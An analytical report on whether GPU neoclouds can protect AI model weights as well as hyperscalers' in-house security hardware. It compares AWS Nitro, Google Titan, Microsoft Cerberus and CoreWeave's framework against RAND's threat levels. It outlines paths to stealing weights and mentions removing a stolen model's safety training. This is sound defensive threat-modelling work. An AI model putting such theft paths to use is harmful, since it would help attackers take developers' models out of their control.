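# Can GPU clouds buy the protection for AI model weights that hyperscalers build into their own chips?

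## What must be protected, and what parity would mean

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer produces by training the model on enormous amounts of data. A computer that has the weights and a short description of how they fit together can run the model. Few AI developers own all the machines their models run on, so most rent servers full of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI) from cloud companies. The hyperscalers, here Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, are the largest general-purpose clouds, and they guard their servers with security chips and network cards they design themselves. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Fluidstack are younger, mainly rent out clusters of GPUs, and buy the equivalent parts from suppliers. Whether the bought parts protect a model's weights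 as well as the hyperscalers' own is a question of both engineering and evidence, because customers can see very little of what is inside either kind of cloud's machines.

A thief who copies a model's weights does not have to repeat the training. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while producing a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) cost less than half a cent. Those prices are from an earlier generation of models, but they show how much a thief can save. The sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stolen weights with stolen research ideas. It finds that the ideas are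 valuable only to a thief with the engineers and hardware to use them, while the weights give "immediate, deployable capability".

A developer also cannot undo the loss of its weights. It can change a stolen password or cut off an abusive customer, but it cannot recall a copied file. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, adds that whoever holds the weights can remove the model's safety training, and that the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what. RAND, relying on press reports about leaks from Meta and Mistral, counts at least one and arguably two cases in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its day leaked.

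The size of frontier model weights offers limited protection against theft. They run to terabytes, but a 400-gigabit-per-second network port, which is common on GPU servers, could in principle transfer a terabyte in 20 seconds. A thief may not need all the data. RAND points out that models still perform decently when each weight is reduced to four bits, and that for some architectures a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

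### One server, from power-on to first answer

Each GPU server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board with its own processor and network connection. It starts up as soon as the rack supplies standby power, before anyone switches the server on. The operator can use it to power the server up or down, monitor it, open a remote console and overwrite the code in its chips. "Operator" here means the company that runs the machines, including its staff with privileged access. Through the BMC, a technician in another city, or an intruder who has taken it over, can do most of what a technician at the rack could do without opening the server.

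The code in those chips is firmware, the low-level software that a chip runs before an operating system loads. The BMC, the main processor, the network card, each GPU and the drives all have it. Altered firmware is dangerous because it survives a reinstalled operating system and can give false information to everything that starts after it. The usual defence is a root of trust, a hardware block whose identity and first code all later security checks depend on. It checks the signature on the next piece of code before letting it run and records a cryptographic fingerprint of it. That code does the same for the next piece, and so on. The hardware can then sign the list of fingerprints and send it to an outsider. This signed evidence of what the hardware is and what software it has started is called attestation. A modern server contains several roots of trust, perhaps one on the board and others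 inside individual chips. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded, is an open-source design for a root of trust that any chip maker can build into its chips.

Once the board's firmware has passed its checks, the host processor starts, sets up its memory and looks for attached devices. On a shared machine, it then loads a hypervisor, software that divides the server into virtual machines for several customers, or tenants. On bare metal, it loads an operating system installed by a single tenant, who rents the whole physical server and usually has full administrator rights.

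A server's network traffic passes through its network card, which on many newer servers is a data processing unit (DPU). A DPU has its own processor and operating system, and the operator can keep control of it even when the tenant controls the rest of the server. Because the DPU sits between the host and the network, it can restrict which other machines and which storage the host can reach. An intruder with full control of the host still has to get past the DPU.

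Model weights are normally encrypted on disk and over the network, and the host decrypts them when they arrive. On an ordinary server, they then sit as readable data in host memory and cross the PCIe link (the board-level connection between processor and GPU) unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists who could read them there: the hypervisor, the host operating system, another tenant with enough privilege, and anyone with physical access. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that the host copies the weights into the GPU's own high-bandwidth memory when the service starts, and they stay there unchanged for as long as it runs. A model too large for one GPU is spread over many, so the links between GPUs and the network between racks also carry pieces of the model. Training clusters hold weights too, but those weights keep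 changing, and the machines are fewer and more closely controlled than the rented hardware that holds many identical copies of a model in service.

Jain and colleagues explain that a raw dump of GPU memory can be useful even without a map of its contents. Common serving software stores weights in long, unbroken, predictable blocks, so the bytes themselves show where one layer ends and the next begins. The researchers have some reason to stress the danger, since they propose a defence, software that scrambles the layout. But they also cite Hermes, an earlier attack by other researchers, which reconstructed a neural network without loss from recorded PCIe traffic alone.

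GPU confidential computing, a mode in which the processor and GPU keep code and data hidden from the host's owner and prove it by attestation, covers much of this route. Jain and colleagues say that most inference (the running of a trained model) still happens without it because of the slowdown, but they give no figures. Sources also disagree about how the mode protects GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the memory of NVIDIA's H100 as unprotected and says the newer B100 encrypts it, though no cloud then offered a B100 in that mode to test. The Blackwell benchmark also reports that the newer generation encrypts GPU memory, but Jain and colleagues describe the weights there as plaintext behind access controls on both generations. The difference matters a great deal if an attacker can probe the memory chips, but may matter little if the attacker has only software access.

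### Five paths to the weights

RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. Many of them, such as phishing a researcher, have little to do with the choice of cloud, but five paths depend on who built the machine and who runs it.

The first path to the weights is through another tenant, who may share the server, the network or the links between GPUs. On bare metal, a previous tenant may also have left altered firmware on the machine. The second path is through the operator's own staff, who have broad access. Even in a confidential deployment, where the operator is supposed never to see the weights, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes the platform operator responsible for the physical host, firmware rollout, the network, storage, monitoring and incident response. The third is through firmware and management controllers, because an outsider who gets into a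 BMC may gain much of the operator's power. The fourth is the supply chain, since a part can arrive compromised or a supplier's update can compromise it later. Hyperscalers that design their own chips still face this risk because they depend on other firms to manufacture them. The last is physical access, which lets someone put a probe on a link or carry off a drive. NVIDIA lists physical attack as something its confidential mode does not protect against.

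The paths overlap (a bribed technician may well go in through the BMC), so it is best to sort attacks by the person or component the attacker compromises first. A protection's trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for it to hold, and each path corrupts some part of that base. RAND stresses that effort on one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Its experts largely agreed about ordinary digital intrusion, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and the recruitment of insiders. Those are three of the five paths here, so some of the comparison between clouds rests on fairly uncertain estimates of the threat.

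### What each kind of cloud designs, buys and leases

Hyperscalers and neoclouds both buy GPUs from NVIDIA, but hyperscalers also design their own security chips, network cards and often server boards, and they write the hypervisor that separates tenants. Neoclouds buy these components or do without some of them. The analyst Roy Illsley told Computer Weekly's *Neoclouds* that neoclouds began by buying or leasing GPUs from NVIDIA and reselling them in slices. They have since added their own software, and CoreWeave is working with NVIDIA to build CoreWeave's software into NVIDIA's reference architectures, which are blueprints for whole systems.

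Neoclouds also differ from hyperscalers in that they tend to offer bare metal, because virtualisation slows the machine down. A bare-metal tenant shares the machine with no other tenants, but there is also no operator's hypervisor to separate that tenant from the rest of the cluster. The DPU and the network switches must enforce that separation from outside the host. The operator must also be able to restore the firmware to a known state after a tenant with administrator rights leaves.

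GPU clouds also supply hyperscalers. Nscale, a GPU cloud, has agreed to supply Microsoft with about 12,600 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs at a data centre in Sines, Portugal. Computer Weekly reports that about 23,000 more at a second site in Loughton, England, will power Azure services from early 2027. A contract with a hyperscaler therefore does not establish who operates the machine or whose security hardware is in it.

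### The attackers, on RAND's scale

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of operation a system at each level should withstand, and set benchmark security measures for each. The operation sizes in the table are upper bounds.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Size of the operation | What the benchmark asks of a rented server |
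|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Ordinary cloud instances will do |
| SL2 | Professionals after an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | A standard cloud's guarded data centre will do |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | No machine shared with another organisation; a cloud network reserved for sensitive data |
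| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state backing | At least a separate room; confidential computing; source-code audits for all hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state infrastructure | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that nobody had yet built in 2024 |

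The definitions of the higher security levels give less assurance that the attacker will be stopped. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations against it, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. For SL4, RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not isolate weights well enough, though "a more boutique service" might. A neocloud that fits out a hall for one customer is arguably closer to that than a hyperscaler's standard offering. Also for SL4, RAND singled out network cards and GPUs, which neoclouds buy from other companies, as a particularly large gap in source-code auditing.

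The levels come from structured expert judgement, and nobody has calibrated them against real break-ins. RAND interviewed 32 people, scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, and placed each defence at the lowest level where the attack it counters became feasible. The experts converged on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, and others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

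This 2024 scale is still in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce its attacker definitions but rename the levels WSL1 to WSL5, to keep weights separate from research insights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), an industry group's draft standard for the top level, acknowledges contributions from the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but states that this does not imply their endorsement. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, refers to SL4 and SL5 in presenting a whitepaper it published with Anthropic. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and getting to SL3. That is one informed person's estimate and is well over a year old, but it suggests that the choice of cloud matters most at SL3 and SL4.

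### Parity

Two clouds have weight-security parity if they resist the same named attacker equally well on every path to the weights, and the evidence for that resistance is equally strong. A comparison can go wrong if the security property, the level of assurance or the attacker differs between the two clouds.

Parity first requires that both clouds provide the same security property. Both may advertise "isolation", but if one enforces it in a card that the tenant's machine cannot reprogram and the other enforces it in software on that machine, the properties differ. Parity also depends on assurance, which is how a customer would know that the property holds. A company's own statement is the weakest evidence. An outside review is better, such as one under OCP SAFE, a scheme of the Open Compute Project (an industry body for shared hardware designs) in which approved firms review device firmware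 and publish short reports. Attestation that the customer can verify covers the machine actually in use, which a review cannot, but it shows only which code started, not whether that code is any good. A cloud gets no extra credit here for using its own chip. Finally, the comparison must assume the same attacker. Two defences are not equal just because both have held so far, if one has faced a crime syndicate and the other an intelligence agency.

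Parity is also relative, so two clouds could match on every path and both fail to stop an SL4 attacker. Strength on one path doesn't make up for weakness on another, so each path needs its own assessment.

| Path | Property both clouds must offer | Evidence that would count | Where RAND's levels make demands | Do bought parts match in-house ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring tenant | No other customer, past or present, can reach the server's memory, network or GPU links | Published design; outside attempts to break the isolation | SL3: no shared machines | |
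| Operator's staff | No employee, whatever their privileges, can read weights in use | Attestation that the customer verifies | SL3: insiders count as attackers | |
| Firmware and management controllers | Altered code either fails to start or shows up in the signed record | Independent firmware review; signed fingerprints | SL2: prompt firmware updates; SL4: source-code audits | |
| Supply chain | Checks catch a compromised part or update before it can touch the weights | Provenance records; reviews of suppliers | SL3: suppliers as secure as the developer | |
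| Physical access | Probing or removing hardware yields no readable weights | Laboratory attacks on the hardware; site inspections | SL1: guarded data centres; SL4: confidential computing that resists physical attack | |

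## The case for security hardware designed in-house

Hyperscalers argue that designing their own hardware lets them remove functions an attacker could abuse. An ordinary server lets administrators log in, read memory when something breaks, and rewrite firmware, and the operator restricts each of these with passwords and permissions. A company that designs the card, the chip and the firmware can leave these functions out, so neither a bribed technician nor an intruder with the technician's stolen password can use them. On this view, a cloud that buys a finished card also gets every function the supplier included for its other customers.

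AWS makes this argument at length for its Nitro System, which it says underlies every EC2 instance launched since the start of 2018 (AWS, 2024). EC2 is AWS's computer rental service, and an instance is one rented machine, virtual or physical. Before Nitro, the hypervisor relied on a privileged management system called Dom0, which ran on the same kind of general-purpose processor as the customers' virtual machines. AWS's *The Nitro System journey* describes how the company moved Dom0's jobs onto separate hardware step by step until it had replaced every component. Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, designs that hardware, and AWS engineers write its firmware.

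### Nitro from power-on

A Nitro server runs the customer's work on its main board, which has ordinary Intel or AMD processors or AWS's own Graviton. Everything that interacts with the outside world runs on one or more Nitro Cards, each a self-contained computer connected to the main board over PCIe. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the order in which the parts start.

The server's main card, the Nitro Controller, starts first. It is the server's root of trust, and the chain of checks begins with permanent code inside its chip. A trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip that protects keys, releases the keys for the rest of the system only if nothing has changed. Otherwise, the remaining data stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service before any customer uses it.

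Meanwhile, the Nitro Security Chip on the main board holds the processors and the BMC in reset. The Controller checks the BMC's firmware, the BIOS (the processor's start-up code) and all other system firmware before it signals the Security Chip to let the processors and BMC start. A BMC normally starts first, which makes it a good place to hide altered code, and this start-up order removes that hiding place.

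The Nitro Security Chip keeps working after start-up, intercepting every attempt to write to the board's firmware storage, so the main processors cannot update firmware even on bare metal. If this works as described, a tenant cannot leave altered firmware for the next tenant. The chip can also firewall the link between the baseboard management controller (BMC) and the main processors. The BMC connects to the Nitro Cards over a private network, and the Nitro Controller is the only gateway between the server and the services that manage it. An intruder on AWS's management network would therefore have to get through the Nitro Controller before reaching the BMC.

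The cards also encrypt storage and network traffic. AWS says the keys exist in readable form only in the cards' volatile memory, where neither its staff nor customer code on the main processor can access them. This encryption protects model weights on the way to the server, but other parts of the design have to protect them once they arrive.

On a shared server, one of those parts is the Nitro Hypervisor, which divides up memory and processors and assigns devices, including GPUs, to virtual machines. AWS left out nearly everything else, including network software, a general-purpose file system, peripheral drivers and a shell. The Controller supplies a fresh signed copy of the hypervisor through a read-only drive. The hypervisor can be this small because the cards handle networking and storage instead of the host. AWS could divide the work this way because it wrote the software for both the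 cards and the hypervisor.

The components also never initiate communication. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller, which waits for commands from the management services. Logs and performance figures leave the server only when those services request them. An attempt by either component to open an outbound connection would indicate a bug or a break-in, and AWS says it would trigger an alarm. This makes it harder to smuggle weights out through the lower layers of the machine, but it does nothing to stop a thief who has broken into the customer's own software, because the design must still allow the customer's ordinary network traffic.

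### What staff can still do

According to AWS, even its most privileged operators can maintain its servers only through a limited set of administrative interfaces, none of which can return customer data. AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review those interfaces. According to the German edition of its report, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), each call needs a short-lived token that works only for the resources named in it. Quotas limit how many servers one misused authorisation can affect. The system logs every call, including failed ones, and AWS monitors the logs for suspicious patterns. A malicious administrator could still cause trouble, but the reviewers compare the effect to that of a minor hardware failure.

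AWS concedes that this restriction makes some subtle faults harder to debug. When its engineers cannot debug a fault on the server where it occurs, they have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. This is modest evidence that the restriction is real, since a company with a secret back door would have less need to do this.

The people who write and sign the firmware hold the most remaining power. AWS can replace the critical control firmware on the cards, and the whole hypervisor, while customers' instances keep running, so it can fix vulnerabilities faster than a cloud that must schedule downtime with each tenant. But this also means that "no mechanism exists" describes only the code AWS has signed so far. A later release could add a mechanism, and whether that would go unnoticed depends on AWS's internal reviews.

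### NCC Group's review and the contract

AWS engaged NCC Group in late 2022, and the reviewers did their work in early 2023. They assessed seven claims:

1. Staff have no way to log in to a Nitro host.
2. The administrative interfaces cannot reach customer content on it.
3. Staff cannot reach customer content in a server's local instance storage or on encrypted remote volumes.
4. Staff cannot read encrypted network traffic.
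5. Every administrative call requires authentication and authorisation.
6. The system records every such call.
7. Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authenticated service, and staff cannot install code on them directly.

Redford and Kuan found that the architecture fully supported all seven of AWS's claims. AWS quotes their finding in English as "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" those claims. They also argue that AWS has no business reason to let staff see customer data and a strong reason to prevent it.

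The review's scope was narrow, though. The reviewers left out the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their firmware and software, and the physical environment. They relied mainly on interviews with senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, and on documents that AWS supplied. They did no hands-on testing and did not review any component's implementation in detail. They would reject a claim only if the design could not meet it, and they expressly do not vouch that the servers match the design. The review is therefore good evidence that AWS's account is coherent and that its engineers could defend it to informed outsiders over several months. It does not rule out a coding error on a Nitro Card, and it is more than three years old.

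AWS also makes this claim in its contract, where Section 96 of the terms updated in May 2026 states that AWS personnel have no access to customer content on Nitro instances and that "no technical means or APIs" exist for reading or copying it. Misrepresenting this to every EC2 customer would be a serious matter for a public company, so the clause is stronger evidence than marketing material. But its value to an AI developer has limits. The section names instances and encrypted volumes but does not mention GPUs. It concerns AWS's personnel and does not address a compromised supplier. Damages after a breach also would not undo the copying of a model.

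AWS's terms also require customers to waive any right of physical access to its servers, so customers cannot inspect the hardware that holds their weights. For Outposts, the Nitro-based racks that AWS installs on a customer's premises, the terms withdraw any commitment that depends on AWS running the physical security. AWS does not say which commitments those are, but it plainly treats physical security as part of the protection.

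### The Nitro Isolation Engine

NCC Group did not examine the hypervisor's code, but AWS has since supplied a different kind of evidence about a small part of it. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced a component that sits beneath the Nitro Hypervisor and controls the processor's memory translation tables. These tables map the addresses a virtual machine uses to physical memory, and a virtual machine cannot reach memory that its table omits. The rest of the hypervisor cannot touch customer memory itself and has to go through the engine's narrow interface, so a bug in the larger program should no longer expose customers' data.

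AWS's engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors. They then verified it in Isabelle/HOL, an interactive theorem prover that checks every step of a proof people supply. Unlike testing, which tries particular inputs, a proof covers all inputs the formal model allows. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented the work in 2026, group the results into three properties.

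The first is functional correctness. Every verified operation does what its specification says, always finishes, and never crashes or corrupts memory. The second is confidentiality, which they prove in a form known as noninterference. Suppose that an observer $o$ cannot tell system state $s$ from state $t$, written $s \sim_o t$, because the two differ only in another virtual machine's private data. If the same operation turns $s$ into $s'$ and $t$ into $t'$, then

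$$s \sim_o t \;\Rightarrow\; s' \sim_o t',$$

apart from disclosures that the design explicitly permits. No sequence of verified operations can therefore carry the private data to the observer. The third property, integrity, is that an operation on one virtual machine leaves another's private state unchanged.

The models and proofs have grown from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 in the 2026 paper. They depend on assumptions, including the correctness of the Rust compiler and the hardware, as Saidi states in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. A proof would not rule out a processor flaw that leaked data through timing, for instance, if its model of the processor omitted that flaw.

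AWS has formally verified only part of Nitro's isolation component so far, so Saidi's description of Nitro as "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor" is generous. Chong and colleagues report that the proof covers the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility operations and some error handling. They expect to add the management of PCI devices and virtual interrupts later. GPUs are PCI devices, so the proof does not yet cover handing a GPU to a virtual machine, which is probably the step that matters most here.

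The engine became generally available in June 2026 on all instances with Graviton5, the newest of AWS's own processors. Neither Saidi nor Chong and colleagues name a server with GPUs or Trainium, AWS's own AI chip, that runs it. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) is broader and presents the engine's whitepaper as covering isolation "across all AWS workloads". Going by the more specific accounts, the proof does not yet cover the machines that run frontier weights. Proof of isolation between customers would also matter less there, because a developer that rents whole GPU servers shares them with no other customer. Such a developer would gain more from the barrier between the virtual machine and the hypervisor.

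Saidi says AWS plans to open the source code and the proofs to third parties. Outsiders could then check whether the specification means what customers think it means, a check Isabelle cannot perform.

### Google, Microsoft and what ownership adds

Google designed its own security chip, Titan, and introduced it in 2017. Titan sits between a server's boot firmware and the components that run it, and can hold the machine in reset until it has checked the firmware's signature. It also gives each server a cryptographic identity. These functions are close to those of the Nitro Controller and Security Chip together. Titanium, a later Google system, moves network and storage work from the host processor to dedicated hardware. One of the first server families to use Titanium had a network processor that Google designed jointly with Intel, so even a hyperscaler's card can be partly a supplier's product.

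Microsoft's Cerberus is a security microcontroller that controls access to a server's firmware storage. Microsoft contributed the design to the Open Compute Project, so other companies can build it. Azure Boost does for Microsoft roughly what the Nitro Cards do for AWS. In November 2024, Microsoft announced its own DPU for Azure Boost and the Azure Integrated HSM, a hardware security module (a chip that stores encryption keys and does the cryptography inside itself). It said it would install an HSM in every new server from 2025. An attacker who controls the host can use a key through the module but cannot extract it. The module does not protect weights that the host has already decrypted.

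The three companies have used their custom hardware differently. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google's Access Approval let customers accept or refuse certain staff requests to access their data, which implies that staff have some way to reach it. Designing its own chips lets a company remove operator access, but the company still has to decide to do so and accept that debugging will be more awkward.

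A cloud can get some of what Nitro provides without owning the design. It can buy a separate computer for networking and control, such as NVIDIA's BlueField DPU. It can also buy checks on firmware before start-up, and the Cerberus design for these is public. Owning the design lets a cloud remove functions that a chip supplier's other customers would need, and plan the card, the hypervisor and the management software as one system. It also means the card's firmware updates don't involve an outside supplier. In the conclusion of its Nitro whitepaper, AWS credits its custom silicon and firmware, together with a virtualisation stack tuned to them.

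The same concentration weakens the evidence, because one company designs the card, writes its firmware, signs the updates, runs the servers and publishes the account of how they behave. When a supplier builds the card and a cloud runs it, each has some reason to check the other, at least in principle. In-house design also doesn't always cover the whole server. On an NVIDIA machine, the weights are processed inside a chip that NVIDIA designed, with firmware that NVIDIA wrote, just as they would be at a neocloud. AWS designs the accelerator too only on machines that use its own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia.

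### What a customer can check

Wilson, an AWS vice president, told the Confidential Compute Summit that claims without assurance are "veneer security". By that standard Nitro does fairly well on paper, but customers can confirm little of it on the servers they rent.

| Claim | What a customer can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own software started unaltered | Signed measurements from NitroTPM, AWS's virtual TPM | The AWS hardware and firmware that produce the measurements |
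| AWS staff cannot log in or read memory | The service terms; NCC Group's findings on the design | That this server's firmware matches the design, and that later releases will too |
| A bare-metal tenant cannot rewrite firmware | A tenant can try it on its own server | That the protection held for earlier tenants |
| Virtual machines cannot read each other's memory | On Graviton5, AWS's descriptions of the proofs | The compiler, the hardware and every function outside the proofs |
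| Staff cannot reach data on a GPU or Trainium chip | AWS's published statements | The accelerator's firmware and its connection to the host |
| Nobody can tamper with the hardware | Audit certificates for the data centre | Everything inside the building |

Attestation is the only item in the table that gives signed evidence about the machine in use. AWS describes it as proof that an instance is running only trusted software, drivers and boot processes, which means it covers what the customer loaded. Customers cannot use it to compare the firmware on the underlying Nitro Cards with code that an outsider has read, so it cannot establish that operators lack access. For that, customers depend on AWS's word, a contract and a review of the design.

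AWS says that no Amazon employee can access data that customers send to an AI accelerator or GPU, and its examples include Trainium and four families of NVIDIA GPU instance (AWSInsider, 2024). This protection relies on giving employees no route to the data, rather than on encrypting it in the accelerator. AWS does encrypt the main memory of instances on recent processors, but it mentions a separate key for each instance only where the customer turns on an AMD feature called SEV-SNP. In *Nitro System security in context*, AWS says that staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the data-centre floor, and that it keeps drives under its control until it has securely decommissioned them. These are sensible measures against physical theft, but they would be easier to credit if customers' own experts could inspect the data centres.

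### The 2024 plan to encrypt weights all the way to the GPU

In March 2024 AWS proposed something that would have reduced this dependence on trust. Amazon (2024) announced that customers would be able to send encrypted weights straight to NVIDIA's GB200, a Blackwell-generation chip, and AWS set out a similar aim for its own Trainium2 that spring. The plan used Nitro Enclaves, isolated compartments within a customer's instance that have no persistent storage and no remote login. It would have worked in this order:

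1. The customer encrypts the weights under a key that it controls in AWS's Key Management Service.
2. An enclave starts next to the customer's instance, and the key service passes the key directly to it.
3. The enclave hands the key to the GB200 without exposing it to the instance.
4. The GPU uses the key, while the links between GPUs and the network between servers encrypt whatever passes over them.

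Neither AWS's operators nor an intruder who had taken over the customer's operating system would hold the key. Ordinary Nitro has no comparable protection against such an intruder. That protection may be the more valuable of the two for an AI developer, whose own software is probably easier to break into than a Nitro Card.

Amazon also said in the announcement that NCC Group had independently verified Nitro's protection of code and data during processing. That considerably overstates the review, which examined the design of administrative interfaces and excluded the Nitro Cards. NCC Group had also finished the review a year before NVIDIA unveiled Blackwell.

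AWS probably never made the planned feature generally available in the form it announced. AWS's page on confidential computing, in a copy from June 2026, lists Nitro, Enclaves, NitroTPM, memory encryption and attestation, but no path from an enclave to a GPU. Wilson's 2026 timeline of Nitro milestones, which runs from the original launch through Enclaves and instance attestation to the Isolation Engine, also omits it. His slide on AI workloads relies on Nitro's general protection and on machine images that a customer can attest. AWS advertises its security milestones carefully and would have good reason to mention the first encrypted route for weights into a GPU. It might still have delivered some of the pieces without advertising them, or offered the whole feature to selected customers.

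AWS does document attestation of the instance, which lets a developer release the key to its weights only after the instance has proved which software it started. The key then goes to the instance, and the decrypted weights pass through its memory, where anyone who later takes control of the developer's operating system can copy them.

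## The case that the same protection can be bought

AWS bought a chip designer and spent years replacing parts of its servers to build Nitro. Supporters of buying argue that a cloud starting today can skip most of that work because suppliers now sell standard versions of what hyperscalers once had to invent. Some of these products can supply proof of their state, so a customer can check a cloud instead of trusting it. A supplier that serves the whole market can also spend more on one design than any single cloud could justify.

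### What suppliers now sell

Many of the parts needed for this protection come in the same rack as the GPUs. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which CoreWeave linked into multi-rack clusters in September 2026, holds 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and a set of BlueField-4 DPUs. A neocloud that buys the rack therefore gets the DPUs too, but still has to configure them well.

The parts can also provide evidence about themselves, a process called attestation. According to NVIDIA, its BlueField-3 DPU and ConnectX-7 network card support attestation through an open standard called SPDM. In the switches for NVIDIA's GB200 racks, a separate root of trust attests the BMC's firmware in the same way. Google developed its own system for attesting machines, but Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes an architecture designed to work with SPDM too. Bought and in-house hardware may therefore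 come to produce similar evidence.

A cloud can also hire another company to watch for intruders. CrowdStrike and CoreWeave's *CoreWeave Partners with CrowdStrike to Secure Mission-Critical AI Workloads at Scale* describes round-the-clock threat hunting and incident response for CoreWeave's customers, provided by the security company CrowdStrike. The drawback is that each supplier with privileged software on a server becomes part of the trusted computing base.

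### Checking instead of trusting

NVIDIA publishes a blueprint for running a proprietary model on machines its owner does not control. The weights arrive encrypted. The software that will run them starts in a small virtual machine, which the processor and GPU keep closed to the host. The hardware then signs a record of what it started. A service called a key broker checks this record and releases the decryption key only if it passes. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also disables remote login and the administrator's command line inside the virtual machine. The operator's staff can still log in to the host, but they should find nothing readable there.

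If this works, a neocloud's customer gets evidence that comes from the makers of the processor and GPU and that the neocloud cannot forge. Nitro does not provide such evidence. This is probably the best argument for buying, because a neocloud's short track record matters less if the neocloud cannot read its customer's data.

A customer who checks the evidence still has to trust NVIDIA to protect its certificate authority and to build hardware that measures itself accurately. In the GB200 switches, for example, the certificates that establish each device's identity lead back to that authority.

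Cohere, an AI developer, already sells a service built this way. Cohere says its Encrypted Vaults run models on confidential processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and that neither Cohere nor the cloud operator can see customers' prompts or the answers. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes attestation as a way for customers to verify the protection themselves instead of trusting the company. The service shows that the parts can support a commercial product, but Cohere advertises it as protection for customers' data. Protecting weights from the operator uses much of the same technology, and *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, covers both purposes.

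### One design for many clouds

Designing a security chip, testing it and paying outsiders to attack it cost roughly the same whether the chip goes into ten thousand servers or ten million. A supplier can spread that cost over every cloud that buys the chip. When one customer finds a flaw, the supplier can fix it for all of them. Shared designs such as Caliptra, and shared reviews such as OCP SAFE's, let competing suppliers share this work too.

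This part of the argument is weaker than the part about checking. A supplier with a large budget may not spend it on security, particularly if its customers choose mainly on speed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run enough servers to spread the cost of developing their own chips. A flaw in a shared design also exposes every cloud that uses it until that cloud installs the fix.

### CoreWeave's framework, layer by layer

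CoreWeave has made the fullest public attempt to turn these arguments into a product. On 21 October 2026, at NVIDIA's GTC conference in Berlin, it announced its Zero Trust AI Framework, six layers of protection designed so that customers need not trust CoreWeave itself. Chen Goldberg, who runs its product and engineering, said the framework "replaces assurances with architecture". That is a fair description of some of the layers, but several were not yet available in the weeks after the announcement.

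| Layer | Path to the weights it addresses | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-held keys | Physical access, for stolen drives; operator's staff, for stored files | Basic version shipping since August 2025; full version due in limited form by the end of 2026 |
| Support access by consent | Operator's staff | Shipping since March 2026, for customers who ask for it |
| Attestation | Firmware and management controllers; part of the supply chain | Announced as available, with little public detail |
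| In-use protection | Operator's staff | Planned |
| No use of customer data | None of the five | A promise |
| Network encryption | Physical access, for tapped cables | In use, according to CoreWeave |

**Customer-held keys.** The announcement describes Remote Key Encryption in the present tense, but in mid-November CoreWeave's security page still listed it as "Limited Availability in Q4 2026". The customer's main key stays in a vault the customer already runs, and CoreWeave derives the keys it needs from that main key. The customer decides how long each derivation lasts and can refuse the next one. This gives the customer control over stored weights but doesn't protect weights that servers have already decrypted.

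The version customers can use now gives them less control. CoreWeave's *About SSE-C* explains that the customer sends the key with each request to store or fetch a file. CoreWeave uses the key to encrypt or decrypt the file, then keeps only a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. An intruder in the right part of CoreWeave's systems could still capture the key as it passes through. Google's equivalent has the same weakness, because the raw key stays in the storage system's memory until the request is complete, according to Google Cloud's *Customer-supplied encryption keys*. Google also accepts keys held in an outside key manager, as Google Cloud's *Customer managed keys* describes, so Remote Key Encryption would roughly match something a hyperscaler already sells.

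**Support access by consent.** CoreWeave's March 2026 release note, *Support Access Management*, says that employees have no standing access to customers' environments and must submit a request that expires. Customers can approve or refuse these requests only if they turn the feature on. According to CoreWeave's technical guide, *Support access management*, each request names the system, the permissions and the reason, and lapses if nobody at the customer approves it within two hours. An approved request lasts eight hours by default, and CoreWeave records the commands the employee runs.

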